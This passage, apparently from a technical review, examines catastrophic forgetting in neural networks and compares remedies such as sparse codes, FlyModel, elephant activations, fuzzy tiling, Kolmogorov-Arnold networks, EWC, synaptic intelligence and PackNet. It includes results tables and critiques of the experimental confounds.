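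In another test, the network learned 100 versions of the digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Keskinen held c fixed and raised α, mainly to make the slopes sparser. The network then remembered the first version better and learned new ones about as well as before, at least until α became very high. This suggests that sparse gradients add protection beyond that of sparse features, although raising α also changes the features somewhat.

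### Competition in the output layer

Most classifiers turn their scores s into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = e^(s_c) / (sum of e^s over all classes), and use −ln p as the loss for the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of any other class c is p_c. A step on a new example therefore lowers the weight from unit i to an absent old class by

η p_c h_i

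Training on an example of a new class pushes the old classes' scores down and the new class's score up, whatever the hidden features are. The features determine only how much this push changes the scores on old inputs. Those scores don't change at all if the features are fixed, old and new inputs share no active units, and the output layer has no biases. But suppose an old and a new input share five active units, each with a value of 1. Suppose also that the network gives the old and new classes a probability of one half each on the new input, and that the learning rate is 0.1. One training step on the new input then lowers the old class's score on the old input by 0.25 and raises the new class's score there by the same amount.

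The push weakens as p_c falls, but it never changes direction. It also acts on any output biases. Bricken and colleagues found that their network gave large biases to the current classes, which explains the 20% in their table. Removing output biases from the other methods they tested made no difference, presumably because those networks had enough other sources of interference.

*Label Mapping Neural Networks with Response Consolidation for Class Incremental Learning* (2019) calls the effect softmax suppression. One remedy is to leave some classes out of the update. *Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) describes two versions, one that trains only the correct class's output weights and one that skips every class missing from the current batch. *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) computes a separate softmax over the new classes, but reports that some bias towards them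 remains. This is to be expected, because such an update doesn't stop the new classes' scores from rising on old inputs.

The competition also affects the hidden layer. Masip and colleagues find that when two tasks use the same output weights, the update has an extra term that suppresses features predictive of the old task.

### Where FlyModel's protection comes from

*Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021) describes FlyModel, which avoids most of these problems by training very little of the network. It copies a circuit that flies use to learn associations between smells and reward or punishment. Each hidden unit sums a small random selection of the inputs, and only the most active units, about 5% in the fly, stay on. The connections from the inputs to the hidden units never change. When an example of class j arrives, the model adds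 βh_i to the weight from each active unit i to class j, capping each weight at 1, and changes no other weights.

The researchers tested FlyModel on 20 classes of digits and clothing, learned two at a time with a shared output layer. It finished at 75% accuracy, 11 points below an ordinary network trained on all the classes together. They then tested versions with a different output layer or a dense code. With the same sparse code but a standard output layer, which trains the weights of every class, accuracy fell to 54%. With a dense code, the two kinds of output layer averaged 7%, when guessing would give 5%. On 100 classes of photographs, FlyModel scored 41%, and the sparse version with the standard output layer scored 21%.

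FlyModel's update rule alone makes the order of the training examples irrelevant. The rule only ever adds non-negative amounts, so each final weight is the sum of its additions or 1, whichever is smaller. Training on the classes one after another therefore gives exactly the same model as training on them all mixed together. FlyModel still lost an average of seven points on each task after learning it, but this must come from having more classes to confuse, because the old classes' weights never change after their own task.

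None of this depends on sparsity. The sparse code serves to make the classes distinguishable. Shen and colleagues prove that it can separate classes that overlap in the original inputs, so that a simple average of each class's codes is enough to classify them. With a dense code, the limit of 1 would probably also leave most classes with nearly the same weights. Each class has about 6,000 training images and β was 0.01, so a weight reaches the limit if its unit's average activity for the class exceeds about 0.017.

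Shen and colleagues also compared FlyModel with the perceptron, a learning rule that changes weights only after a mistake and lowers those of the wrongly predicted class. Lowering those weights sped up early learning but also sped up forgetting, especially between similar digits such as 3 and 5. Removing this step made little difference as long as the model still learned only from its mistakes. Learning from every example brought the large improvement, and it also makes the final weights independent of the training order.

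A comparison by Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Episodic looking*, supports this account. They trained several small classifiers on features from a frozen image network. The labels were broad categories, such as fish, and each new phase brought an unfamiliar kind of example, such as sharks. The average loss of accuracy on kinds learned earlier was:

| Classifier | Code | Output weights that learn | Forgetting |
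|---|---|---|---|
| FlyModel | Sparse | Correct class only | 0.015 |
| Running average of each class | Dense | Correct class only | 0.023 |
| Sparse distributed memory network | Sparse | All classes | 0.040 |
| Single linear layer | Dense | All classes | 0.064 |
| Network with fixed sparse masks | Sparse | All classes | 0.101 |

The two methods that update only the correct class forgot least, and one of them has no sparse code. In the last network, a fixed random projection chose the active units, so the active sets could not change, yet it forgot the most. Its active sets overlapped heavily between some different categories. Those for sharks and whales overlapped by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.9 for two images of the same class. The methods also trained for different lengths of time, so the smaller gaps in the table may not mean much.

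### Sparse data and shared directions

So far, sparsity has meant that few hidden units are active at once. The data can also be sparse, meaning that each input contains only a few of many possible concepts. A network may then represent more concepts than it has hidden units by giving each concept a direction across many units and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other, but the overlap also means that training on one concept can affect another.

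Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied this with artificial data whose underlying concepts they knew. A fixed random network turned each combination of concepts into an input, and each task used its own set of concepts. The trained network had fewer hidden dimensions than a task had concepts, so some concepts had to share dimensions. For each concept, the researchers fed the network that concept alone and recorded the hidden vector. The vector's length measured how strongly the network represented the concept, and the projections of the other concepts' vectors onto its direction measured its overlap with them.

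Sparser data produced more overlap between the representations of different concepts, but more overlap did not always lead to more forgetting. The concepts forgotten fastest had weak representations as well as high overlap, while the network tended to retain strongly represented concepts even when they shared directions with many others. Overlap dropped briefly at the start of each task and then grew again.

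These results provide little evidence about whether sparse hidden activity prevents forgetting, because the researchers varied the sparsity of the data and never required the hidden units to be sparse. They also mixed stored old examples into all the training, so replay may partly explain why strong representations survived.

The measurements also have limits. Doubling the length of every vector quadruples the overlap score without changing any angle. Sparser data gave longer vectors, so some of the extra overlap may come from their length. Wasilewski and colleagues counted a concept as fading only when its vector became shorter, but Masip and colleagues point out that a vector can also rotate away from the direction that later layers read. The network then can no longer use the concept, even though its representation is just as strong.

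### A direct test of sparse updates

*Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (Barari, Kim and MacLellan, 2025) tested sparse updates more directly. Its network, CobwebNN, is a tree of concepts, each with a typical input and a set of label probabilities. In sparse mode, an example trains only the concepts along one path through the tree. In dense mode, it trains every concept in proportion to how well each one fits the example. The researchers divided each of four image collections into ten blocks, with one chosen class appearing only in the first two blocks.

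Accuracy on the chosen class declined gradually in both modes, with no substantial difference between them. Barari and colleagues say in their abstract that sparse updates help mitigate interference, but they call the results of this experiment inconclusive in their discussion. They suggest that other factors, such as gradient descent and the tree's inability to reorganise itself, probably caused most of the forgetting and hid any benefit from sparse updates.

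The two modes may also have been more alike than their names imply. CobwebNN scores how well an image fits a concept using a bell curve centered on the concept's typical input. If one concept's squared distance from the image is 10 less than another's, it gets about 150 times the weight. Differences of that size are probably common because images have hundreds of pixels. If so, a dense update would train little more than one path.

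Changing the learning rule had a much clearer effect. The researchers compared sparse CobwebNN with a similar fixed tree that replaces gradient descent with a running count, mean and variance for each concept. The (N+1)th example moves a concept's mean by 1/(N+1) of the distance to the new input, so all the examples assigned to that concept have equal weight. This tree's accuracy on the chosen class stayed stable, while CobwebNN's fell sharply.

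## Can a network be designed so that each update stays local?

One way to keep updates local is to choose an activation function that makes both the features and the activation slopes sparse. Lan and Mahmood did this, and they took their goal from He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. He and Su call a network locally elastic if a training step on one input moves the output a good deal on similar inputs and very little on dissimilar ones. They measure this with a ratio:

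|change in output at x| / |change in output at x_t|

To first order, this is the size of K(x, x_t) divided by K(x_t, x_t), i.e. the leak calculated in earlier sections.

Ordinary networks are already locally elastic to some degree, meaning that a training step on one point changes predictions less at distant points than at nearby ones. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su trained networks on two sets of artificial points. They divided the change in prediction at another point by the change at the trained point, then compared this ratio with the distance between the points. For ReLU networks, the correlations between ratio and distance were −0.97 and −0.92, so the effect of a step faded steadily with distance. For linear networks of the same size, the correlations were weaker, at −0.48 and −0.14.

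He and Su also derived the ratio for a wide ReLU network with random weights in which only the hidden layer learns. It equals the linear network's ratio multiplied by the fraction of units active for x_t that are also active for x. This fraction averages 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the inputs (each extended by a constant 1 for the bias). For two inputs of equal length at 60°, the leak is 50% in the linear network and 33% in the ReLU network, so ReLU reduces the leak but does not make the update local.

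In another test, He and Su trained a network to tell 5s and 9s from other digits. They measured how much a training step on one image changed the output on the others, and used only these changes to separate the 5s from the 9s, grouping 89% of the images correctly. The same method separated 3s from 5s no better than guessing. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports that models with a fixed kernel are far less locally elastic than trained networks, though more so than linear models. He and Su acknowledge that local elasticity still lacks a mathematical foundation, including a meaningful definition of similarity.

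### The elephant function

Lan and Mahmood found that ordinary networks were not locally elastic enough to prevent forgetting, and proposed a bell-shaped activation function:

φ(z) = h / (1 + |z/a|^d)

Here h is the height of the bell. The width, a, is the distance from the centre at which the output has fallen to half of h. A larger d gives the bell a flatter top and steeper sides. They named it the elephant function after the saying that an elephant never forgets. With h = 1 and a = 1, its values are:

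| z | Feature, d = 4 | Size of slope, d = 4 | Feature, d = 8 | Size of slope, d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.004 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The feature is large only when z is between about −a and a, and its slope is large only near −a and a. A unit whose z is far from zero therefore adds almost nothing to either sum in the kernel, unlike an inactive tanh unit.

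Lan and colleagues call a function sparse if it is close to zero over almost all of an unlimited range of z. By this definition, the elephant function is the only one they list that is sparse in both its value and its slope. But the definition is limited, since tanh's slope also counts as fully sparse. In practice, a layer's sparsity depends on the values z actually takes. An elephant layer would be completely dense if every unit had a z near zero, so the researchers start the biases at evenly spaced values to spread the units out.

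Sparse slopes can also be steep. The slope at the edge of the bell is hd/(4a), which is 25 for d = 8 and a = 0.08, the values used in one experiment. Tanh's slope never exceeds 1. The kernel multiplies two slopes, so a single unit near the edge of its bell for both inputs can cause a lot of interference.

### What the theorem covers

Lan and Mahmood prove that K(x, x_t) is exactly zero for a network with one hidden layer of elephant units if h = 1, d goes to infinity, and every unit's z differs between the two inputs by more than 2a. In this limit, the bell becomes a rectangle of height 1 and width 2a. Two values of z more than 2a apart cannot both fall inside the rectangle, so no unit is active for both inputs. They also cannot both fall on an edge, so the products of the slopes are zero.

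In the limit of infinite d, the difficulty that the theorem was meant to address disappears. The activation function becomes a rectangle, whose slope is zero except at its edges, so training almost never changes the incoming weights. The hidden layer is then a fixed sparse code, much like tile coding, and fixed sparse features already protect old answers. With a finite d, the hidden layer can learn, but its features and slopes never reach exactly zero, so the theorem no longer applies.

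The condition on the units is also hard to meet, because it must hold for every one of them. In the researchers' sine experiment, each of 1,000 units receives a single number between 0 and 2 through an incoming weight that starts at random between −1 and 1. With a = 0.08, a unit meets the condition for the inputs 0 and 2 only if its z differs by more than 0.16 between them, which requires a weight larger than 0.08 in absolute value. About 80 units fail even for these two inputs, the farthest apart in the range, and about 160 fail for inputs 1 apart.

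Most of these failures do no harm, because a unit that is inactive for both inputs adds little to K. With the same starting values, about 36 units are active for any given input, meaning that their z lies within the width of the bell. Two inputs share about three of their active units if they are 1 apart, and about 40% if they are 0.2 apart. The network is therefore fairly local at the start, for reasons that the theorem doesn't capture.

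### Learning a sine wave in order

The experiment presented 200 points on the curve sin(πx) in order from x = 0 to x = 2. The network saw each point once, took ten training steps on it with Adam, and moved on. The researchers then measured its squared error at 1,000 evenly spaced points:

| Network | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.473 |
| Sigmoid | 0.458 |
| ELU | 0.452 |
| Tanh | 0.446 |
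| SR-NN (trained to have sparse features) | 0.406 |
| Elephant, d = 8 | 0.008 |

A network that always output zero would score 0.5, so the ordinary networks retained almost nothing useful, and SR-NN retained only a little more. In the researchers' plots, the elephant network's kernel fell quickly to zero away from the current point, while SR-NN's did not.

However, the comparison is confounded by the starting biases. According to the appendices, all the baselines' biases started at zero, while the elephant units' biases were spread between about −2.2 and 2.2. A ReLU unit with one input and no bias has its bend at x = 0, the edge of the input range from 0 to 2. At the start, about half the ReLU units are therefore active for every positive input and the other half for none, so the network is a straight line across the range. A plain gradient step at x = 1 would move the output at x = 2 about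 twice as far as at x = 1. Training can move the bends into the range, but until it does, each update changes the output across the whole range.

Lan and Mahmood attribute the baselines' nearly linear behaviour to having far more weights than they need, but the baselines' zero biases may be just as important. Lan and Mahmood also chose a and the spread of the biases for the elephant network from 25 combinations, whereas they tuned only the learning rate for the ordinary networks. A ReLU network with spread biases would be a fairer baseline. It would probably still forget more than the elephant network, because a ReLU unit stays on for every input on one side of its bend, but the gap might be much smaller.

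A second test is less open to this objection. The researchers trained an elephant network and a ReLU network on the whole curve in the usual way until both fitted it well. They then trained each network to change its output at x = 1.5 from −1 to −1.5. Both learned the new output, but the ReLU network's outputs changed across the whole range, while the elephant network's changed mainly near 1.5.

### Handwritten digits

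Lan and Mahmood compared methods on Split MNIST with a shared output layer, allowing only one pass through the data, with no stored examples and no signal that the task had changed. Their scores for FlyModel and the sparse distributed memory network come from tests by Bricken and colleagues that did not follow these rules. Streaming EWC penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier examples.

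| Network | Passes | Told of task changes | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | No | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| ReLU with streaming EWC | 1 | No | 70.8% | 60.9% |
| Elephant | 1 | No | 72.3% | 80.2% |
| Sparse distributed memory | 500 | No | 69% | 53% |
| FlyModel | 1 | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 1 | No | 65.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional, elephant | 1 | No | 73.2% | 85.0% |

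The elephant networks did best among those that followed all the rules, and their advantage grew as the networks got wider. FlyModel, whose hidden layer is never trained, did even better.

The plain ReLU network's 66.5% accuracy is far above the 19.9% that van de Ven and colleagues reported for an unprotected network on the same division of digits. Lan and Mahmood considered only learning rates of 0.000003 or less, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The elephant function added 6 points to the 66.5% with 1,000 units and 18 points with 10,000.

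The method helped much less with harder images. On Split CIFAR-10 with 10,000 units, the elephant network scored 23.9% and the ReLU network 17.3%. A network that remembered only the last two classes, but perfectly, would score 20%. Features from a frozen pretrained network raised the two networks' scores to 75.5% and 69.7%. On 200 classes of photographs, also with pretrained features, the elephant network was slightly behind with 10,000 units (24.1% against 24.9%) and well ahead with 100,000 (35.0% against 26.4%).

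In all these networks, only the last hidden layer used the elephant function. Using it in every layer made performance worse in early experiments on digits, and Lan and Mahmood think this was probably due to loss of plasticity. So in deeper networks, the lower layers use ordinary activation functions and can still cause interference between inputs.

### Reinforcement learning

A deep Q-network (DQN) is an agent that learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. It usually trains on random samples from a large buffer of past experiences. This is a form of replay, and it hides much of the forgetting. Lan and colleagues therefore shrank the buffer from 10,000 experiences to as few as 32 in four simple control tasks. Each training step uses 32 experiences, so an agent with the smallest buffer trains only on its most recent ones.

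The elephant agents performed well at every buffer size, while agents with other activation functions got much worse as the buffer shrank. In the first version of the work, an elephant agent with a buffer of 32 roughly matched a ReLU agent with a buffer of 10,000 in every task except Pixelcopter, one of the four games tested. This is fairly strong evidence that the elephant function reduces forgetting, because the researchers used the same elephant settings throughout and tuned the learning rate for every agent.

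They also trained DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of it, on ten Atari video games with a buffer of a million experiences. The final scores, averaged over five runs, were:

| Game | DQN, ReLU | DQN, elephant | Rainbow, ReLU | Rainbow, elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 309 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
| Battlezone | 21,664 | 26,176 | 24,104 | 19,600 |
| Bowling | 44 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Double Dunk | −1.9 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
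| Frostbite | 3,074 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 12,996 | 28,411 | 24,583 | 25,421 |
| Name This Game | 3,573 | 4,847 | 12,321 | 11,384 |
| Phoenix | 4,346 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| Q*bert | 11,081 | 15,454 | 14,477 | 16,160 |
| River Raid | 9,560 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |

With DQN, the elephant function beat ReLU in eight games, tied in Bowling and clearly lost in Double Dunk. Other activation functions designed for sparsity beat it in Name This Game and Phoenix. With Rainbow, it did worse than ReLU in five of the ten games, though the margins of error overlap in all five. Much of its higher average comes from Phoenix.

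These gains may not come from reduced forgetting, since a large buffer already protects old experiences. But the gradients for different experiences were close to perpendicular in the elephant agents throughout training, and often were not in the ReLU agents. For algorithms that learn a policy directly, the benefit mostly disappeared. With soft actor-critic, one such algorithm, the elephant function matched ReLU in four of six simulated robot tasks, was slightly worse in one and was much better in one. On a real robot arm, it sped up learning with a buffer of 2,000 experiences but not with one of 200,000.

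### Fuzzy tiling and radial basis units

In *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, Pan, Banman and White (2019) instead make features local by dividing the range of z into k bins and replacing each unit's single output with k outputs, one for each bin. With four bins between 0 and 1, z = 0.3 falls into the second bin and gives (0, 1, 0, 0). These outputs are sparse by construction, but their slope is zero almost everywhere, the same problem the elephant function has when d is infinite.

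The fuzzy version also partly activates nearby bins. If z is outside a bin but less than a chosen distance η from it, that bin's output is 1 minus the distance between them. With η = 0.25, z = 0.3 gives (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0). The neighbouring outputs now change as z changes, so a training signal can reach the incoming weights. If the bins have width δ, at most 2⌊η/δ⌋ + 3 outputs are non-zero, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The researchers used 20 bins with η equal to δ, so at most 5 could be active at once.

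This design keeps every unit trainable but makes updates less local. Wherever z falls within the range, it is on the slope of some neighbouring bin, so by the chain rule a step on a new input can change the incoming weights of every unit. This shifts z for old inputs too, even if they fall into different bins. The shifts may partly cancel across units because their effects on the output differ in sign. By contrast, an elephant unit's incoming weights barely change when its z is far from zero.

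Pan and colleagues trained ReLU networks and fuzzy tiling networks on one example at a time from a source that drifted. The ReLU networks' error began to grow when successive examples were only moderately correlated, while the fuzzy tiling networks' error grew only slightly even when the correlation was very strong. DQN agents normally need a slowly updated copy of the network to provide stable training targets. In three of four control tasks, fuzzy tiling agents learned better without this copy than with it, and better than standard agents.

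The same researchers tested radial basis units, which respond most strongly when z is at a chosen centre c:

φ(z) = exp(−(z − c)² / σ)

Like an elephant unit, a radial basis unit has a small output and a small slope far from its centre. Agents with radial basis units did better than agents with penalties on the size of the features. They did worse than the fuzzy tiling agents, even though the researchers tuned the radial basis agents for each task. Their performance depended heavily on the bandwidth σ.

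Lan and colleagues found that fuzzy tiling did poorly in many Atari games, but they used it with a range of −20 to 20. Pan and colleagues had found that this range worked badly in LunarLander, a simple landing game, and that −1 to 1 worked much better. With 20 bins, the wider range makes each bin 2 units wide, while the elephant units in the Atari tests started with a width of a = 0.1. The choice of range may therefore explain some of the elephant function's lead.

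### Spline networks

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) build locality into their connections. Each connection applies its own learnable curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a weight, and units add up the results. The curve is usually a spline, a sum of small bumps spaced along a grid, with one trainable coefficient per bump. Each bump is zero outside a short stretch of the grid, so training on an example changes only the coefficients of bumps near the connection's input value.

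The original KAN paper showed that this reduced forgetting when a network learned a function of one variable piece by piece. A later test on images contradicted the common inference that KANs forget less in general. *KAN or MLP* (2024) divided MNIST into three tasks with a shared output layer. After the last task, the largest KAN scored 0% on the first two tasks and 95% on the third. An ordinary network with about as many weights scored 74%, 65% and 88% on the three tasks.

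In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a KAN to add binary numbers, and it forgot almost nothing over five tasks. This is weak evidence that its updates stay local, because the network adds one pair of digits at a time. Its input is two bits and a carry, so there are only eight possible inputs, and the tasks keep repeating them. Training on the first task also lowered the error on all the later ones.

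Decimal addition is more informative. Each new task damaged performance on the earlier ones, and finer grids reduced the damage. After all five tasks, loss on the first had risen by 0.68 with a grid of 10 intervals, 0.62 with 15 and 0.57 with 20. Forgetting was also roughly proportional to the overlap between the parts of the curves that the tasks used. These results support the idea that locality helps, but doubling the resolution removed only about a sixth of the forgetting.

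On images, Rahman and colleagues compared transformers with KAN layers against ordinary transformers with an additional penalty against forgetting. The KAN version retained more on CIFAR-10 and less on the harder Tiny ImageNet. Some of these tests used fewer than ten images per task. They also inserted small trainable KAN modules, or adapters, into two Llama 2 language models and taught the models a few facts at a time. After five rounds, the KAN adapters retained more than ordinary adapters in 9 of 16 comparisons at one adapter size and 13 of 16 at a larger one. The KAN adapters had about ten times as many trainable weights, which may explain some of their advantage.

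### Why locality gets harder in many dimensions

A KAN's first layer processes each input coordinate separately. Two photographs of different things may have the same brightness at hundreds of pixels, and they use the same coefficients at each of those pixels. Suppose two inputs have a 10% chance of being close enough in any one coordinate to share coefficients. The chance that they share none is 90% with one coordinate, 35% with ten and 0.003% with a hundred. *FEKAN* (2026) likewise notes that high-dimensional tasks tend to overlap more, which makes forgetting more likely.

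An elephant unit has a related weakness. It responds to a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is active for every input in a flat slab that runs across the whole input space. Two very different inputs can lie in the same slab.

One could instead require that a training step on x_t not affect any input that differs from it by more than some distance δ in at least one coordinate. *Distal Interference* (van Deventer and Bosman, 2024) proves that such a model must be enormous if it can also learn at every input. On a grid of inputs spaced more than δ apart, the model needs a non-zero gradient at each point to learn there, and the gradients at any two points must be perpendicular. A model with P weights can have at most P mutually perpendicular non-zero gradients, so it needs at least as many weights as there are grid points.

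If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, even a lenient δ of 0.9 makes every corner of the input space a separate point. There are about a million corners with 20 inputs and more than 10³⁰ with 100. Real data fill only a small part of this space, though, and the proof requires interference of exactly zero. A network can have far more nearly perpendicular gradients than exactly perpendicular ones, although small amounts of interference in the same direction add up.

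Van Deventer and Bosman also built a spline network of practical size with a weaker guarantee. A step is guaranteed to leave the output at x unchanged only if x differs from x_t by more than δ in every coordinate. In their experiments, this guarantee was not enough to prevent forgetting without changes to the training data or algorithm. Elephant units have a similar guarantee, with hidden units in place of coordinates.

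### Less generalisation, and widths that need tuning

A network whose updates stay local can infer less from each example. In the sine experiment, an elephant unit with an incoming weight of 1 responds strongly to a stretch of inputs 0.16 wide, which contains about 16 of the 200 training points. If only ten points were spread over the full input range, the unit would respond strongly to at most one, and the network would have to use its few broader units to fill the gaps.

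Pan and colleagues saw this drawback in LunarLander when they varied the range covered by the 20 bins and measured how many active features different inputs shared. Ranges of ±0.1 and ±1 worked well. With ±10 and ±20, many inputs fell into the same bins and performance was poor. With ±0.01, the features overlapped little, but performance was also poor. They suggest that the agent generalised too little to learn efficiently.

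The best width, a, for elephant units also varies from task to task. For DQN, the best value was around 0.1 in Battlezone and around 1.2 in Q*bert. Lan and colleagues report that d matters less, but they have no principled way to choose a. The best value seems to depend on the data and on the number of inputs to each layer. In most of their later experiments, they rescale the inputs to the elephant layer and let training adjust a and h for each unit. Someone training on a stream of unknown tasks would still have to pick the starting values before seeing the data.

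## What is gained by restricting which weights may change, and in which directions?

The designs so far are meant to limit interference by changing the network's features. Another approach restricts the weight updates instead. Some methods penalize changes to weights that are important for old tasks, and some freeze those weights completely. Others let every weight move, but only in directions that leave the old outputs unchanged.

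### Penalising changes to important weights

The two-task formula included an optional penalty for moving any weight, which in the small example reduced forgetting and learning equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, gives each weight its own penalty:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

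Here θ*_i is the weight's value at the end of the old task, F_i measures how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the overall strength.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given the old task's data, some settings of the weights are more probable than others, and this probability distribution contains all the information the data provide about the weights. The distribution is far too complicated to store, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_i. The more tightly the old data constrain a weight, the narrower its curve and the larger its F_i.

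F_i is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. It is the average squared derivative of a label's log probability with respect to weight i, taken over old inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Near a minimum of the loss, F_i equals the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, but computing it requires only first derivatives.

The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a million weights require a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which treats the weights as independent. In the small example, the old output's gradient is (1, 1, 0), so with squared loss the diagonal entries are 1, 1 and 0. EWC therefore corrects the new answer by changing only the third weight, and the old answer stays right.

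Suppose instead that the new input has features (0, 1, 0) and its output should rise by 1. Raising the second weight by 1 and lowering the first by 1 would achieve this without changing the old output. With the full Fisher matrix, this change would incur no penalty, but the diagonal version used in EWC penalises both movements. With λ = 1, EWC raises the second weight by 0.5, which moves the new output halfway to its target and also changes the old output by 0.5.

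The diagonal can also make the penalty too weak. If 1,000 weights each affect the old output equally and all move by the same small amount, their effects add up before the loss squares the total. The true rise in the old loss is then 1,000 times the diagonal estimate.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one Atari game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were useful. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher matrix, did as much harm as noise that mostly avoided the important weights. They concluded that EWC underestimated the importance of some weights.

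A network trained with EWC learned several versions of the handwritten digits with shuffled pixels while keeping high accuracy on the earlier ones. An equal penalty on all weights protected the first version but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC was also tested on agents learning sets of ten Atari games, with each game scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Agents with plain training stayed below a total of 1 out of 10. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, though they did not match ten separate networks. They also had some weights specific to each game and a separate buffer of recent experiences for each, so EWC was not their only protection against forgetting.

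Later results vary. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC reduced forgetting significantly compared with plain training on shuffled and rotated digits, but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. Other researchers found little or no benefit on similar tests (see the table below). Differences in the penalty's strength and the learning rate may explain much of this variation.

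### Measuring importance during training

EWC estimates importance from the final weights. Synaptic intelligence, a method from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, keeps a running total during training of how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss. At every step, it adds

ω_i ← ω_i − g_i Δθ_i

where g_i is the loss gradient and Δθ_i is the weight's movement. At the end of the task, it divides this total by the square of the distance the weight has travelled, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result takes the place of EWC's F_i in the penalty.

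A loss with a single weight shows why dividing by the squared distance makes sense. If the loss is ½H(θ − θ*)² and training moves the weight a distance d to the minimum, the loss falls by ½Hd². Dividing by d² gives ½H, and multiplying this by the square of any later movement away from the minimum gives the exact rise in the old loss. With many interacting weights, the result is only approximate. Noise in the gradients also tends to inflate the totals, so the penalty usually has to be scaled down.

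Zenke and colleagues tested this on Split MNIST with a separate output layer for each pair of digits. By the end, average accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance without protection, but only slightly with synaptic intelligence. The two penalties performed about equally on shuffled digits, probably because their importance estimates are correlated.

Both methods need little memory, since they store only an old value and an importance for each weight. But a penalty only discourages harmful changes, and a large enough error on the new task can outweigh it. The benefit also depends on whether the tasks share an output layer. On Split CIFAR-10 with separate output layers, Hidekel and Raviv measured a final accuracy of 88.4% with EWC and 79.2% without protection, but with a shared output layer such penalties barely helped.

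### Giving each task its own weights

Freezing the important weights prevents them from changing at all. PackNet, from Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, makes room for this by pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero. It exploits the fact that a large trained network can usually lose most of its weights with little effect on its accuracy. For each task, PackNet repeats these steps:

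1. Train all the free weights on the task, using the frozen weights of earlier tasks as they are.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the newly trained weights to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining new weights to recover the lost accuracy, and then freeze them.
4. Store a mask that records which weights the task uses, and release the pruned ones for the next task.

At test time, the task's mask switches off every weight added later. The network then computes the same outputs as when training on that task ended, so it forgets nothing, no matter how long it trains on other tasks or how different they are. This guarantee does not depend on the linearised regime. It requires the training program to block the whole update to a frozen weight, because momentum and weight decay can change a weight even when its gradient is zero. Mallya and Lazebnik also froze the offsets and normalisation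 settings after the first task.

Unlike the active sets of sparse features, PackNet's masks depend only on the task and cannot shift during training.

Mallya and Lazebnik started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added three more tasks. The error rates, averaged over the orders in which they added the tasks, were:

| Task | New output layer only | PackNet, 75% pruned each time | Separate network per task |
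|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Total size | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

The drop in ImageNet accuracy came from the initial pruning, and later tasks did not add to it. The single network did nearly as well on the new tasks as separate networks would have, at about a quarter of their total size.

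### What frozen weights cost

Each task leaves fewer free weights for the next. In a version that pruned half the weights after ImageNet and 75% of the newly trained weights after each later task, the network had about 67 million free weights after ImageNet, 50 million after one more task and 37 million after two. The error on cars was 16.0% when Mallya and Lazebnik added that task first, 18.3% when they added it second and 19.9% when they added it third. If the pattern continued, the tenth added task would keep only about 1.3 million weights.

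However, some tasks need few weights of their own. When cars came first, pruning 90% of the newly trained weights left the task with just 5% of the network but raised the error only from 15.8% to 17.8%. A fixed pruning rate does not adjust for such differences. In *Powerpropagation*, Schwarz, Jayakumar and colleagues instead try increasingly sparse masks for each task until accuracy on held-out data falls below a chosen target. Their method also selects which old weights each task uses, whereas PackNet uses all of them for every new task. To make pruning less harmful, they train a value v for each weight and set the weight to v|v|^(α−1), with α above 1. Gradient steps then change small weights less than large ones, so more weights stay near zero.

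Freezing weights also prevents later learning from improving performance on old tasks, though new tasks can still build on features learned for old ones. In an ordinary network, training on a new task changes shared weights, and this sometimes improves performance on old tasks.

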